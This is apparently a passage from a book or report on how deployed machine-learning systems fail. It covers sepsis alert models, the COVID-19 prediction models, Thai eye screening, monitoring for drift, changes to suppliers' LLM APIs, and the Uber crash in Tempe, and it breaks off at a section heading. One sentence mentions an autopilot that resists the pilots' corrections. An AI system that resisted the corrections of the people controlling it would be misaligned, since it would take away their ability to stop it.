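The fall in AUC from at least 0.76 to 0.63 looks like a robustness failure, since the model did worse at a hospital outside its developer's tests. But the Michigan researchers also measured performance differently. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and left out scores from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis.

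Epic's target therefore included only sepsis that clinicians had recognised, and dated it from when they recognised it. The original model also used antibiotic orders as an input, but doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection. A model like this can score well by detecting the doctor's suspicion, but an alert at that point gives the doctor no new information.

Another comparison suggests that much of the fall came from timing. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 63% when the data stopped before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% when they stopped before anyone ordered a blood culture. These figures are probably AUCs, in which case the last is barely better than chance. The earlier cutoffs can explain that decline without any change of hospital. The Epic model's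 failure is thus at least partly one of specification, even though researchers found it through external validation, a standard test of robustness.

The case also has features of an assurance failure. Hospitals had the records they needed to test the model, but many health systems install such tools without checking them locally. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, which could mean they had learned to ignore it or were too busy to respond.

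#### Why most alerts are false

Most of the model's alerts were false partly because sepsis is fairly rare, the same effect as in the earlier example of label shift. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the model flags, and specificity is the share of other patients it correctly leaves alone. If prevalence is the share of patients who are ill, the proportion of alerts that are correct is

sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

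Take a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, used on 1,000 patients.

| Prevalence | Ill patients | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 5% | 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |

To get back to 67% at the lower prevalence, the model could give at most 20 false alerts among the 950 patients who are not ill, which requires a specificity of about 98%. A supplier can therefore accurately report the same sensitivity and specificity to two hospitals, even though nurses at one will see nearly five times as many false alerts for each correct one.

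#### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, built with a different technique and designed to let hospitals adjust it using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, using the scores it produced in live operation. For each health system, they found the alert threshold at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

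| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Threshold score | Patients without sepsis flagged | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

The new version did better than the original at every site. Its AUCs were within or above the 0.83 to 0.86 range that Epic had reported, except at Michigan, where the AUC was just below it. But at least 74% of alerts were still false. MetroHealth had the best AUC, yet a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. If sepsis had been as common there as in Oregon, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct.

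The thresholds support Epic's earlier point about tuning. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37.

The study also helps to separate the effect of using a model at an unfamiliar hospital from the effect of harder cases. The original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, even though all four used the same definition of sepsis. The new version was adjusted to local records at every site, but its AUC still varied by 10 points. Much of that remaining variation probably reflects harder cases, because Michigan and Oregon contributed only large specialist centres, where sepsis more often begins after admission and is harder to predict.

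The results may somewhat overstate the model's performance. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered both antibiotics and a culture of blood or another body fluid, and an alert could prompt those orders. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version was introduced, which suggests that this effect was small. The researchers also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model is unreliable for them. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

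Whether an alert counts as correct also depends on how soon sepsis must follow it. The shares in the table include sepsis at any later point in the stay. If only sepsis within the next 12 hours counted, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the number of alerts but would not make each one more accurate.

By August 2025, four years after the criticism was published, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

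### Hundreds of COVID-19 models

The Epic model reached hospitals before outsiders had tested it adequately. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers published hundreds of models. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) reviewed them in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, which they updated over two years, and judged most of them unready for use. They rated each model's risk of bias, meaning the risk that flaws in a study had made the model look better than it was.

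By April 2020, Wynants and colleagues had found 66 models, 34 of which diagnosed covid-19 from medical images, and they recommended none of them. Their final update, from 2022, covered 606 entries for models that predicted who would catch the disease or how ill patients would become, made up of 381 new models and 225 tests of existing models on other data. Only 29 entries, about 5%, had a low risk of bias, while 545 had a high risk and 32 were unclear. They singled out eight models from the low-risk studies, but advised that even models with a low risk of bias should be validated before hospitals used them.

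The most common flaw was too little data, which affected 67% of the entries. The median new model used records from 414 patients, 74 of whom had the outcome it was meant to predict. One early model for severe illness in children used data from 105 patients, only eight of them severely ill. It achieved a perfect score, but its developers tested it on the same patients they had used to build it.

Another early study tested a model on scans of COVID-19 patients from China and of people without the disease from the United States. The model scored 0.996 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A model that had only learned to tell Chinese scans from American ones could have scored just as well, so the test could not establish whether the model recognised the disease.

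Some studies also left out patients who were still in hospital when data collection ended. Suppose that of 100 patients, 10 have died, 40 have gone home and 50 are still being treated. Leaving out the last group gives a death rate of 10 in 50, or 20%. If five of the patients still being treated later die, the true rate is 15%, so a model built on the incomplete records would overestimate patients' risk of death.

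Results were much weaker when researchers tested models elsewhere. Among entries with a low risk of bias, the C index (equivalent to the AUC for yes-or-no outcomes) ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 in studies that developed a model and from 0.56 to 0.78 in external validations. These were mostly different models, so the gap does not measure how much any one model's performance fell.

A high risk of bias means that nobody has good evidence that a model works, though it may still work. This lack of evidence is a different problem from a wrong objective or a change in conditions. It is an assurance problem only if assurance includes evidence gathered before release. About 42% of the new models were available in a usable form such as a web calculator, but the review does not include the number of doctors who used them.

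The final update left out the 125 diagnostic models, including 75 that used images, because ordinary tests for the virus had become widely available. Even a perfectly accurate model could have become unnecessary. None of the three classes (specification, robustness and assurance) covers a project that stops because people no longer need it.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. In Thai clinics, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the pictures to an ophthalmologist, often in batches covering several weeks. The results usually came back one to two weeks later. Google developed a model that could assess a photograph while the patient waited.

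For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics to find out how the model fitted into their work. The study ran alongside a separate test of the model's accuracy. Some nurses hoped to learn from the model, or to use its results to convince doctors who dismissed the nurses' assessments.

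The model had learned from high-quality images, and its designers had set it to reject photographs below a certain standard so that its results would be accurate. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reported that it rejected more than a fifth of the photographs taken by nurses, who were seeing dozens of patients an hour and often working in poor light. Patients whose pictures failed had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing a picture, and were frustrated when they believed a rejected picture showed a healthy eye.

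The system also had to upload each photograph for processing, and several clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

An accuracy figure won't reflect any of this if it covers only the photographs the model accepts. Suppose the model rejects photographs from 200 of 1,000 patients, and 20 of those patients have a disease that threatens their sight. If all 200 make the extra journey, 180 travel for nothing. If 40% stay at home, eight people with the disease may go untreated. The model's accuracy on the 800 accepted photographs is the same in both cases.

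The photographs taken in poor light differed from those in training, which suggests a robustness failure, but the model rejected them, as its designers intended, instead of grading them wrongly. It could also be a specification failure if the designers gave too little weight to the consequences of a rejection. The slow connections are an integration failure, and neither a new objective nor more varied training images would have made the uploads faster. Clinics could have dealt with some of the rejections without changing the model, for example by improving the lighting or by sending rejected pictures to the ophthalmologist as before.

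*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a prospective study in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. Among 7,651 patients, the deep learning system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. Specialists checked every image as a safety measure, so the study does not show what would happen if clinics relied on the system alone. The system referred 31.5% of patients to a specialist because they had signs of disease or poor vision, or because it could not grade their images.

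### TREWS, a sepsis system with better results

Johns Hopkins University's Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) has much better published results than Epic's original model. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes how it works. Its developers used five years of records from three hospitals. The system looks for several patterns of sepsis and accounts for other illnesses that can produce similar signs. After feedback from clinicians, the developers made it wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before sending an alert.

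Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS screened 469,419 patient visits, sent 31,591 alerts and caught 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians entered an assessment for 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they assessed. Epic's original model had caught 33% of cases at Michigan, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The Michigan team decided who had sepsis by applying fixed criteria to the records, whereas the 38% is based on the judgement of clinicians who had just seen an alert. TREWS also issued alerts only after organ dysfunction, which should make them more accurate but could make them later.

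#### Deaths after fast and slow responses

The best-known claim about TREWS comes from a study of more than 590,000 patient visits, summarised in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. The study found that hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. That would be about one life saved for every 30 alerts answered promptly, but only if the prompt response caused the whole difference.

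Nobody decided at random which alerts clinicians would answer quickly. Suppose that 10% of patients with obvious sepsis die and 20% of patients with confusing symptoms die, however fast the response. If 80% of the patients with a fast response are obvious cases, their death rate is

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%

If only half of the patients with a slow response are obvious cases, their rate is

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15%

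The fast group does three points better, even though being faster saved no one. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences in severity, but not for how busy the ward was or everything a doctor notices at the bedside.

Every patient in this comparison had a TREWS alert, so the comparison only measures the benefit of responding to alerts quickly. Measuring the benefit of TREWS itself would require a comparison with similar patients or hospitals without the system. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the research a prospective trial, but *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* classifies it as a cohort study, which is more accurate because the researchers observed patients without assigning them to groups.

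#### Whether TREWS avoided all three kinds of failure

TREWS seems to have done fairly well on specification, because most of its alerts led to a clinician's assessment and more than a third of those assessments confirmed sepsis. Its results at five hospitals are some evidence of robustness, though its developers had learned from three hospitals and it is unclear from the published description how different the other settings were. For assurance, the hospitals could use the recorded assessments to monitor both the system and their staff's response to it, including whether clinicians were ignoring most alerts.

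But TREWS also differed from Epic's model in ways that the three classes don't capture. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* lists differences in training data, prediction target, setting and institutional support, and concludes that no single cause explains the contrast. It still calls the early involvement of nurses and doctors in the design a major factor. That is plausible, since their feedback led to changes in when alerts went off, but the two systems differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how much this involvement contributed.

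#### Trials that measure treatment

A randomised trial avoids comparing fast responders with slow ones, but such trials are rare. Of the 11 studies of machine learning for sepsis in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems*, eight only built and tested models. The other three measured effects on care. One was the TREWS study, another compared one hospital system before and after it introduced an alert, and the third was a cluster-randomised trial in Thailand, which assigned groups rather than individual patients to an alert or to usual care.

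In the Thai trial, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arriving at the emergency department, compared with about 60% in the usual-care group. That difference amounts to one more patient treated within the hour for every 12 with sepsis. After three hours it had narrowed from 8.3 percentage points to 5.5. The trial took place at a single centre, and faster antibiotics are themselves a proxy for survival.

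## Models followed over time after release

A test at one hospital in one year cannot show how a model will perform three years later, because patients, treatments, equipment and the software that supplies the model's inputs all change. Researchers have followed some models for up to a decade and simulated the release of many others. Performance often changes, and noticing this in time is a matter of assurance. The size of the change depends heavily on the model and the measure.

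### How a worse model stays in use

Suppose the hospital's ward model is wrong in 10% of cases at release. A year later, doctors start using a new drug that lowers fever, and the error rate rises to 15%. The hospital can't tell whether a warning was right until it knows what happened to the patient, which may take weeks. It never learns some outcomes, for example because the patient moves elsewhere.

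Meanwhile, the team checks what it can see immediately, such as patients' ages and the number of missing readings, and these look normal. A nurse who distrusts the warnings may not know whom to tell. The IT department may think only the doctors can decide to stop using the model, while the doctors assume only the supplier can switch it off. Fixing only one of these problems may not help much, since a prompt measurement is of little use if nobody can act on it.

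Engineers often complain that outcomes arrive late. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 engineers who looked after models in production, in fields from banking to self-driving cars. One in finance said that outcomes always arrived at least two weeks late and sometimes not at all. Another had spent two to three years building a process for people to label live data.

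### Checking inputs instead of errors

Inputs are available at once, so many teams monitor those. A common check is the population stability index (PSI). The team divides an input such as age into ranges and compares the share of current cases in each range, *a*, with the share in the training data, *e*:

PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*)

The sum runs over all the ranges. If 30% of the patients in the training data were 65 or older and 50% are now, the index is

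(0.5 − 0.3) × ln(0.5 / 0.3) + (0.5 − 0.7) × ln(0.5 / 0.7) = 0.10 + 0.07 = 0.17

By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large change, so 0.17 would warrant a closer look.

The index cannot show whether the model has got worse. If the model errs in 10% of cases at every age, its error rate stays at 10% as the share of older patients grows. If it errs in 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones, the rate rises from 9.5% to 12.5%. If it does better on older patients, the rate falls. The new fever drug raises the error rate without changing the patients' ages, so the index for age stays the same.

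In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) used two public models for detecting disease in chest X-rays to demonstrate the problem. These models turn an image into a long list of numbers, then combine the numbers into a few scores. If a score is the sum of two of the numbers, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the score unchanged. The researchers made changes of this kind, which left every output the same to many decimal places. A check on the internal numbers detected the changes in all six tests, while a check on the scores detected them in none.

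The researchers also altered the images in 30 ways, for example by blurring or darkening them. The check on internal numbers raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the check on scores in 52%. These rates don't measure how often the models got worse, and which signal best predicted harm depended on how the researchers measured it. Both models were less accurate than the researchers had required in advance, so the study is better evidence about alarms than about hospital practice.

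*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) reports the same gap between data drift and model performance in 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. A check that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay, while the model's average AUC barely changed. Kore and colleagues see this as a reason to monitor inputs as well as performance, since a hospital should know when its patient population changes. Such an alarm is a reason to retest the model, but it doesn't show that the model needs replacing.

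A check that detects no change does not prove stability either. When the researchers artificially raised the share of male patients, the check gave a statistically significant result only with samples of 4,000 images and a 40% increase. With samples of 500 images, it never did. A small clinic might need months to take 4,000 X-rays.

### How long it takes to find a rise in error

Measuring errors directly avoids these problems but takes time. Suppose the hospital wants to detect the rise from 10% to 15%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate is still 10%, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of cases it has to check is about

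[(1.645 × √(0.10 × 0.90) + 0.84 × √(0.15 × 0.85)) / 0.05]² ≈ 250

where 1.645 and 0.84 are the values from the bell curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. If the model handles 100 cases a day and staff check 5% of them, they need 50 days to collect 250 cases. The outcome of the last case arrives 30 days later, so the hospital finds the problem after about 80 days. By then the model has handled 8,000 cases and made about 400 more errors than it would have at the old rate.

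| Situation | Cases to check | Days until detection |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 250 | 80 |
| Staff check every case | 250 | 33 |
| Outcomes arrive after one day | 250 | 51 |
| Error rises to 20% instead of 15% | 70 | 44 |
| Error rises only in a tenth of patients, whom staff track separately | 250 | 530 |

Checking every case saves 47 days, but the 30-day wait remains however many cases staff check. The last row is the most worrying, because staff check only one patient from the affected group every two days.

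These figures are optimistic because they assume that the error rises suddenly and that the team starts counting on the day it rises. A real team doesn't know when that day is, so it has to test repeatedly, and each test can raise a false alarm. Stricter tests would reduce false alarms but require more cases.

### What happened to models over several years

The broadest study of ageing models, *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), is a simulation. Vela, Sharp and colleagues used 32 dated datasets on weather, airline delays, waiting times for medical examinations and share prices. They trained four standard types of model on one year of data and tested them on later data, choosing the start date and the gap before testing at random each time. Quality declined with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset.

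The 91% figure does not mean that 91% of models in use get worse. Vela and colleagues never retrained a model once it was "released", and they chose datasets with no abrupt changes, which excludes shocks such as a pandemic. They also compared a model's later error with its error at the start, so a year that was harder to predict could count as ageing. For the 11 sets of share prices, rising prices may account for part of the decline. If a model is always off by 1%, its error in dollars doubles when the price doubles, and the squared error, which they measured, quadruples.

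The study's more useful finding is that models age differently on the same data. A neural network was accurate for about a year and then broke down, while a simpler linear model stayed accurate. These results show that the amount of visible drift is a poor guide to how much a particular model's accuracy will fall. Vela and colleagues go too far in concluding that ageing is separate from drift, because a fixed model's average error cannot change unless something about the data does.

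In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) used a fairer comparison. They trained one model on one year's records and another on the next year's, then tested both on patients from the later year. If the newer model did clearly better, the older one was out of date. Using insurance records mostly from Pennsylvania and New Jersey, they repeated this for 242 outcomes between 2015 and 2020, which gave 1,010 prediction tasks.

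The old model was out of date for the whole population in only 9.7% of tasks, but for at least one subgroup in 93.0%. An algorithm searched for the subgroups in which the old model did worst, and the researchers then tested those subgroups on separate records. This finds problems that don't show up in an average, but some of the subgroups may be small. The algorithm could also define a subgroup partly by its outcome, such as people aged 45 to 50 who turn out to have cancer, and a doctor cannot identify those patients in advance.

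#### Correct rankings with wrong risks

Multi-year clinical studies often find that a model still ranks patients well but predicts their risks inaccurately. The model has lost calibration, the match between predicted risks and how often the event happens. AUC cannot detect this because it measures only ranking, which stays the same even if every predicted risk doubles.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes two long studies, one of kidney-injury models at US veterans' hospitals and one of EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* followed a model of severe tooth loss through eight years of US survey data. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested models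 of sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals.

| Models and period | AUC | Predicted risks |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury, 2003–2012 | Fairly stable at about 0.75 | Increasingly too high |
| EuroSCORE, 2001–2011 | 0.79 to 0.85, with no steady decline | 5.6% predicted and 4.1% died at first; 7.6% predicted and 2.8% died at the end |
| Tooth loss, 2016–2024 | Fell from 0.864 to 0.850 | Accurate at first; actual cases 21% below prediction at the end |
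| German hospitals, up to 2021 | No significant change | Shifted for sepsis and delirium, but not for kidney injury |

The EuroSCORE figures come from 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. By the end, the model overestimated the risk of death by a factor of 2.7, so a patient with a predicted risk of 5% had an actual risk of about 2%. This error would have mattered little to a surgeon who used the model only to decide which patients needed most attention, but a surgeon who refused to operate above a fixed predicted risk would have turned away people who could safely have had surgery.

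The German study is the best evidence that change does not always do harm. Although the models' calibration shifted, the researchers found no significant loss in their usefulness for decisions, measured by weighing correct warnings against false ones, and no surge of alerts during the pandemic. The researchers, some of whom worked for the hospital software supplier Dedalus HealthCare, applied the models to past records rather than following them in live use. *Identifying and evaluating barriers for the implementation of machine learning* reports an experiment on intensive-care data in which drift cut one kidney-injury model's AUC from 0.86 to 0.70 but lowered the AUCs of readmission models by only 0.01 to 0.03.

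Long-term studies are still scarce. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review of medical forecasting, found few that tracked a model beyond 12 months. In research on antibiotic resistance, *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy* found only one study that measured drift as it happened. It argues against assuming that an unmonitored model is stable.

### Language models that the supplier changes

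A company that builds a product on another firm's language model has less control than a hospital with its own model. The company sends text to the supplier's servers through an API, a connection between two programs, and gets an answer back. The supplier can retrain the model, change its hidden instructions or compress it to save money, and the product may then behave differently even though the customer's code is the same.

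*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheap way to detect such changes. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and some APIs return the highest of these. The researchers sent the single letter "x" many times and averaged the probabilities for the first token of the reply, then repeated this later and compared the averages. Because the probabilities vary a little even when the model hasn't changed, the researchers shuffled the two sets of replies at random to see how often chance alone produced a difference that large.

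In tests on five small open models, the method could detect a single step of further training. Checking one model every hour would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. The researchers then monitored 189 connections to models from ten suppliers every hour for more than four months. The six suppliers with the highest rates of change had 36 likely changes in about 31 years of combined tracking, or roughly one per connection every ten months.

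A detected change is not necessarily for the worse, and may come from new hardware rather than a new model. The method also needs the probabilities, which only 23% of the available connections on OpenRouter, a large gateway to language models, returned. *You've Changed* (2025) describes a test that needs only the generated text and proposes that developers share the cost through community-run observatories. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also looks for changes using only the access an ordinary user has, and aims to balance accuracy and cost.

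A company needs its own test tasks with known answers to find out whether the product has got worse, but most of the agent teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed did not have them. Even with such tests, a company may be unable to restore the old model if the supplier has withdrawn it. The change itself is closest to a robustness failure, but the lack of warning and of any way to restore the old model is an assurance failure.

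### When the model changes the outcomes

A model can appear less accurate because doctors act on its warnings. Suppose the ward model flags 100 patients, 50 of whom would deteriorate without early treatment. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 30 of these cases, so only 20 deteriorate. The share of correct warnings appears to have fallen from 50% to 20%, although the model is as good as before.

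The main harm may come from retraining the model on the new records, in which only 20% of patients like these deteriorate. If the hospital sends a warning only when the predicted risk is above 30%, the retrained model will stop flagging them. Doctors will no longer treat them early, and the 30 cases that early treatment had been preventing will occur.

Van Calster and colleagues call this a particularly difficult topic, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the intervention. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, the plan for a study of the T-MACS model, warns that using the model can reduce its measured performance. Using a model can also raise its measured performance, as in the earlier example of beds reserved for high-scoring patients.

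A hospital could measure the true risk by withholding warnings from a random group of patients, but few doctors would accept that once they believe the warnings work. Measuring it before release is safer. Some engineers in Shankar and colleagues' study ran new models in "shadow mode", in which the model makes live predictions that users never see, so the predictions cannot affect the outcomes. But shadow mode cannot test a system that depends on users' reactions, such as one that recommends films, because users don't see the recommendations and so cannot react to them.

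### Alarms that staff ignore

The most common complaint about data errors in Shankar and colleagues' interviews was false alarms. Engineers often set an alarm on every input and output, so even a harmless change could set one off. Suppose a team runs 200 checks a day, and each gives a false alarm on 1% of days. The team would get two false alarms a day on average, or about 200 for each real fault if a fault occurs once every 100 days.

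People then stop responding to alerts. One engineer reported typically ignoring most of them and estimated that 90% were not urgent. At another company, new staff dreaded their weeks on call so much that each shift included a second person, who learned from the first. That company had also built a model to identify alerts that people usually ignored. None of the engineers said their company had found the right level of sensitivity, and one said nobody knew where to set the thresholds.

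The engineers interviewed worried little about the kind of slow drift modelled in the ageing simulations, because they retrained their models, some every hour and others every few months. They worried more about sudden faults such as missing or corrupted data. None reported a scientific method for choosing how often to retrain. One team's model took three to four hours to retrain, so the team started a new run whenever the last one finished.

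Shankar and colleagues recruited the engineers in 2021 and 2022 through their own contacts and online groups, and all of the engineers had a model in production. A later paper on the interviews, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), reports that the main themes had emerged by the sixteenth interview. The researchers are therefore less likely to have missed a problem that is common among similar engineers, but the interviews do not show how common each problem is elsewhere.

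### Whether poor monitoring causes failures

In the 80-day example, the number of additional errors is

extra error rate × cases per day × days until someone stops it

or 0.05 × 100 × 80 = 400. Halving the extra error rate would halve the harm, and so would finding the problem in half the time. But if the drug had never changed the error rate, slow monitoring would have done no harm at all. Poor assurance did not create the errors, but it largely determined how many there were.

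It therefore makes little sense to ask whether such a case was really a robustness failure or an assurance failure. An analyst who counts only one cause per case will probably choose the drug, because it explains why the errors began, and so underestimate the importance of assurance. The exceptions are cases where the lack of control is itself the fault, such as an autopilot that resists the pilots' corrections.

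Poor monitoring cannot explain in the same way why a project never reached production. It may even make the figures look better, since a faulty model can stay in production if nobody checks it. Kalinowski and colleagues' survey suggests that most models are not monitored. A company that starts checking its models may withdraw more of them, so a rise in recorded failures could reflect better assurance.

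Shankar and colleagues call the often-quoted claim that 90% of models never reach production a misguided measure of failure, because engineers try many versions and should keep only the best. An engineer at one company estimated that 40% to 50% of ideas made it to a first launch and that about half of those were later dropped, which would leave about 20 to 25 of every 100 ideas.

### Evidence that monitoring reduces harm

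The clearest real case of monitoring followed by action comes from the University of Michigan's hospital. Ji and colleagues write that a sepsis alert there began giving spurious warnings in April 2020, as the pandemic changed the mix of patients, and that the hospital switched it off. According to Cabanillas Silva and colleagues, the alert rate had more than doubled. But one case cannot show how much harm switching it off prevented, or how many patients with sepsis the alert would still have caught.

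Most other evidence comes from simulations with old records. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, the average gap between predicted and actual risk was 5.2 percentage points without retraining and 3.1 with weekly retraining. The Brier score, an average squared error in which lower is better, improved from 0.123 to 0.113. The study did not test whether the better predictions would have changed anyone's treatment.

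Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used records of 143,049 patients in Toronto to simulate a model that predicts deaths in hospital. They found that updating the model when its inputs changed worked better than updating it at fixed intervals or not at all. An improvement is plausible, but the reported 0.44 rise in AUC during the pandemic is not. Because an AUC cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, close to guessing, although the model had scored between 0.75 and 0.87 for the main groups of diagnoses.

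The evidence for staged release is mainly engineers' accounts. Ten of the 18 engineers interviewed by Shankar and colleagues described releasing models in stages, from test systems to a small share of users and then to everyone. One said this had made a chatbot launch successful, because the team caught strange replies early and added rules to block them. None of these accounts includes a count of the errors that staged release kept from users.

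The benefit of releasing a model to a small share of cases first depends on the total number of cases. If an online shop makes 100,000 recommendations a day and takes a day to notice a fault and reverse the release, a rise of five percentage points in the error rate causes 5,000 more bad recommendations. Releasing the model to 1% of customers first would reduce that to 50. A hospital with 100 cases a day would have only one case a day in a 1% trial, so it would need more than eight months to collect the 250 cases it has to check.

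Rollback, which means returning to an earlier version, works well when a new release is faulty and the old one was sound. It does not help when conditions have changed, because the earlier model was trained on even older records. After the introduction of the new fever drug, the hospital would need to retrain the model, fall back on a simple rule that does not use temperature, or switch the warnings off.

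*Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* proposes a framework for combining preventive and reactive maintenance in hospitals but does not test it. Research on retraining and maintaining medical models is largely missing, as the title of a review of models for eye care suggests (*Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*). None of these studies ran a direct test, which would randomly assign similar hospitals to closely monitored or ordinary use of the same model and then compare patient outcomes.

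## Official investigations and company post-mortems

Unlike people who classify incidents from press reports, accident investigators can obtain a vehicle's logs and question the people who built it. A company examining its own failure can use its own records. Investigators or companies had such inside access in four cases: a fatal crash of an Uber test car, an injury involving a Cruise robotaxi, the closure of Zillow's home-buying business, and an OpenAI model that the company decided not to release.

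Outsiders can check some of these cases much more thoroughly than others. The Uber crash led to a public accident report with data for each fraction of a second, while OpenAI explained its decision mainly in a few remarks to a newspaper.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. The software was driving, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), sets out what the software recorded.

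| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
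| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her when the car was about 350 feet away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever it relabelled an object, it also discarded the object's earlier positions. If a person is 6 metres from the car's lane and, half a second later, 5.3 metres from it, the person is approaching at 1.4 metres per second and will reach the lane in just under four seconds. But if the software relabels the person at the second reading, it has only that one position and cannot calculate a speed.

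The software also predicted paths from the goals it assigned to each type of object. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and it treated an unidentified object as stationary. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted that the woman would cross, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

#### The delay before braking

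The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so it had programmed the software to wait one second while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. The operator got no alert when the wait began. After the wait, the software could brake hard only if that would still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

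Uber had also limited how hard the software could brake, to 7 metres per second squared, and how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. A rough calculation shows how much these rules mattered. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and had about 22 metres to go. If braking builds up at a steady rate *j*, the speed after *t* seconds is

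*v* = 19.3 − *jt*²/2

until the braking reaches its maximum. With *j* = 5 and no wait, the car would have reached the woman after 1.24 seconds at 15.5 metres per second, or about 35 mph. Removing the wait alone would therefore have reduced the speed of the impact by only about 4 mph. Uber later raised the limit on build-up to 20. With that limit and no wait, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph.

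Recognising her earlier would have helped far more. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In the company's simulation, the new version identified the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time.

#### The operator and the company

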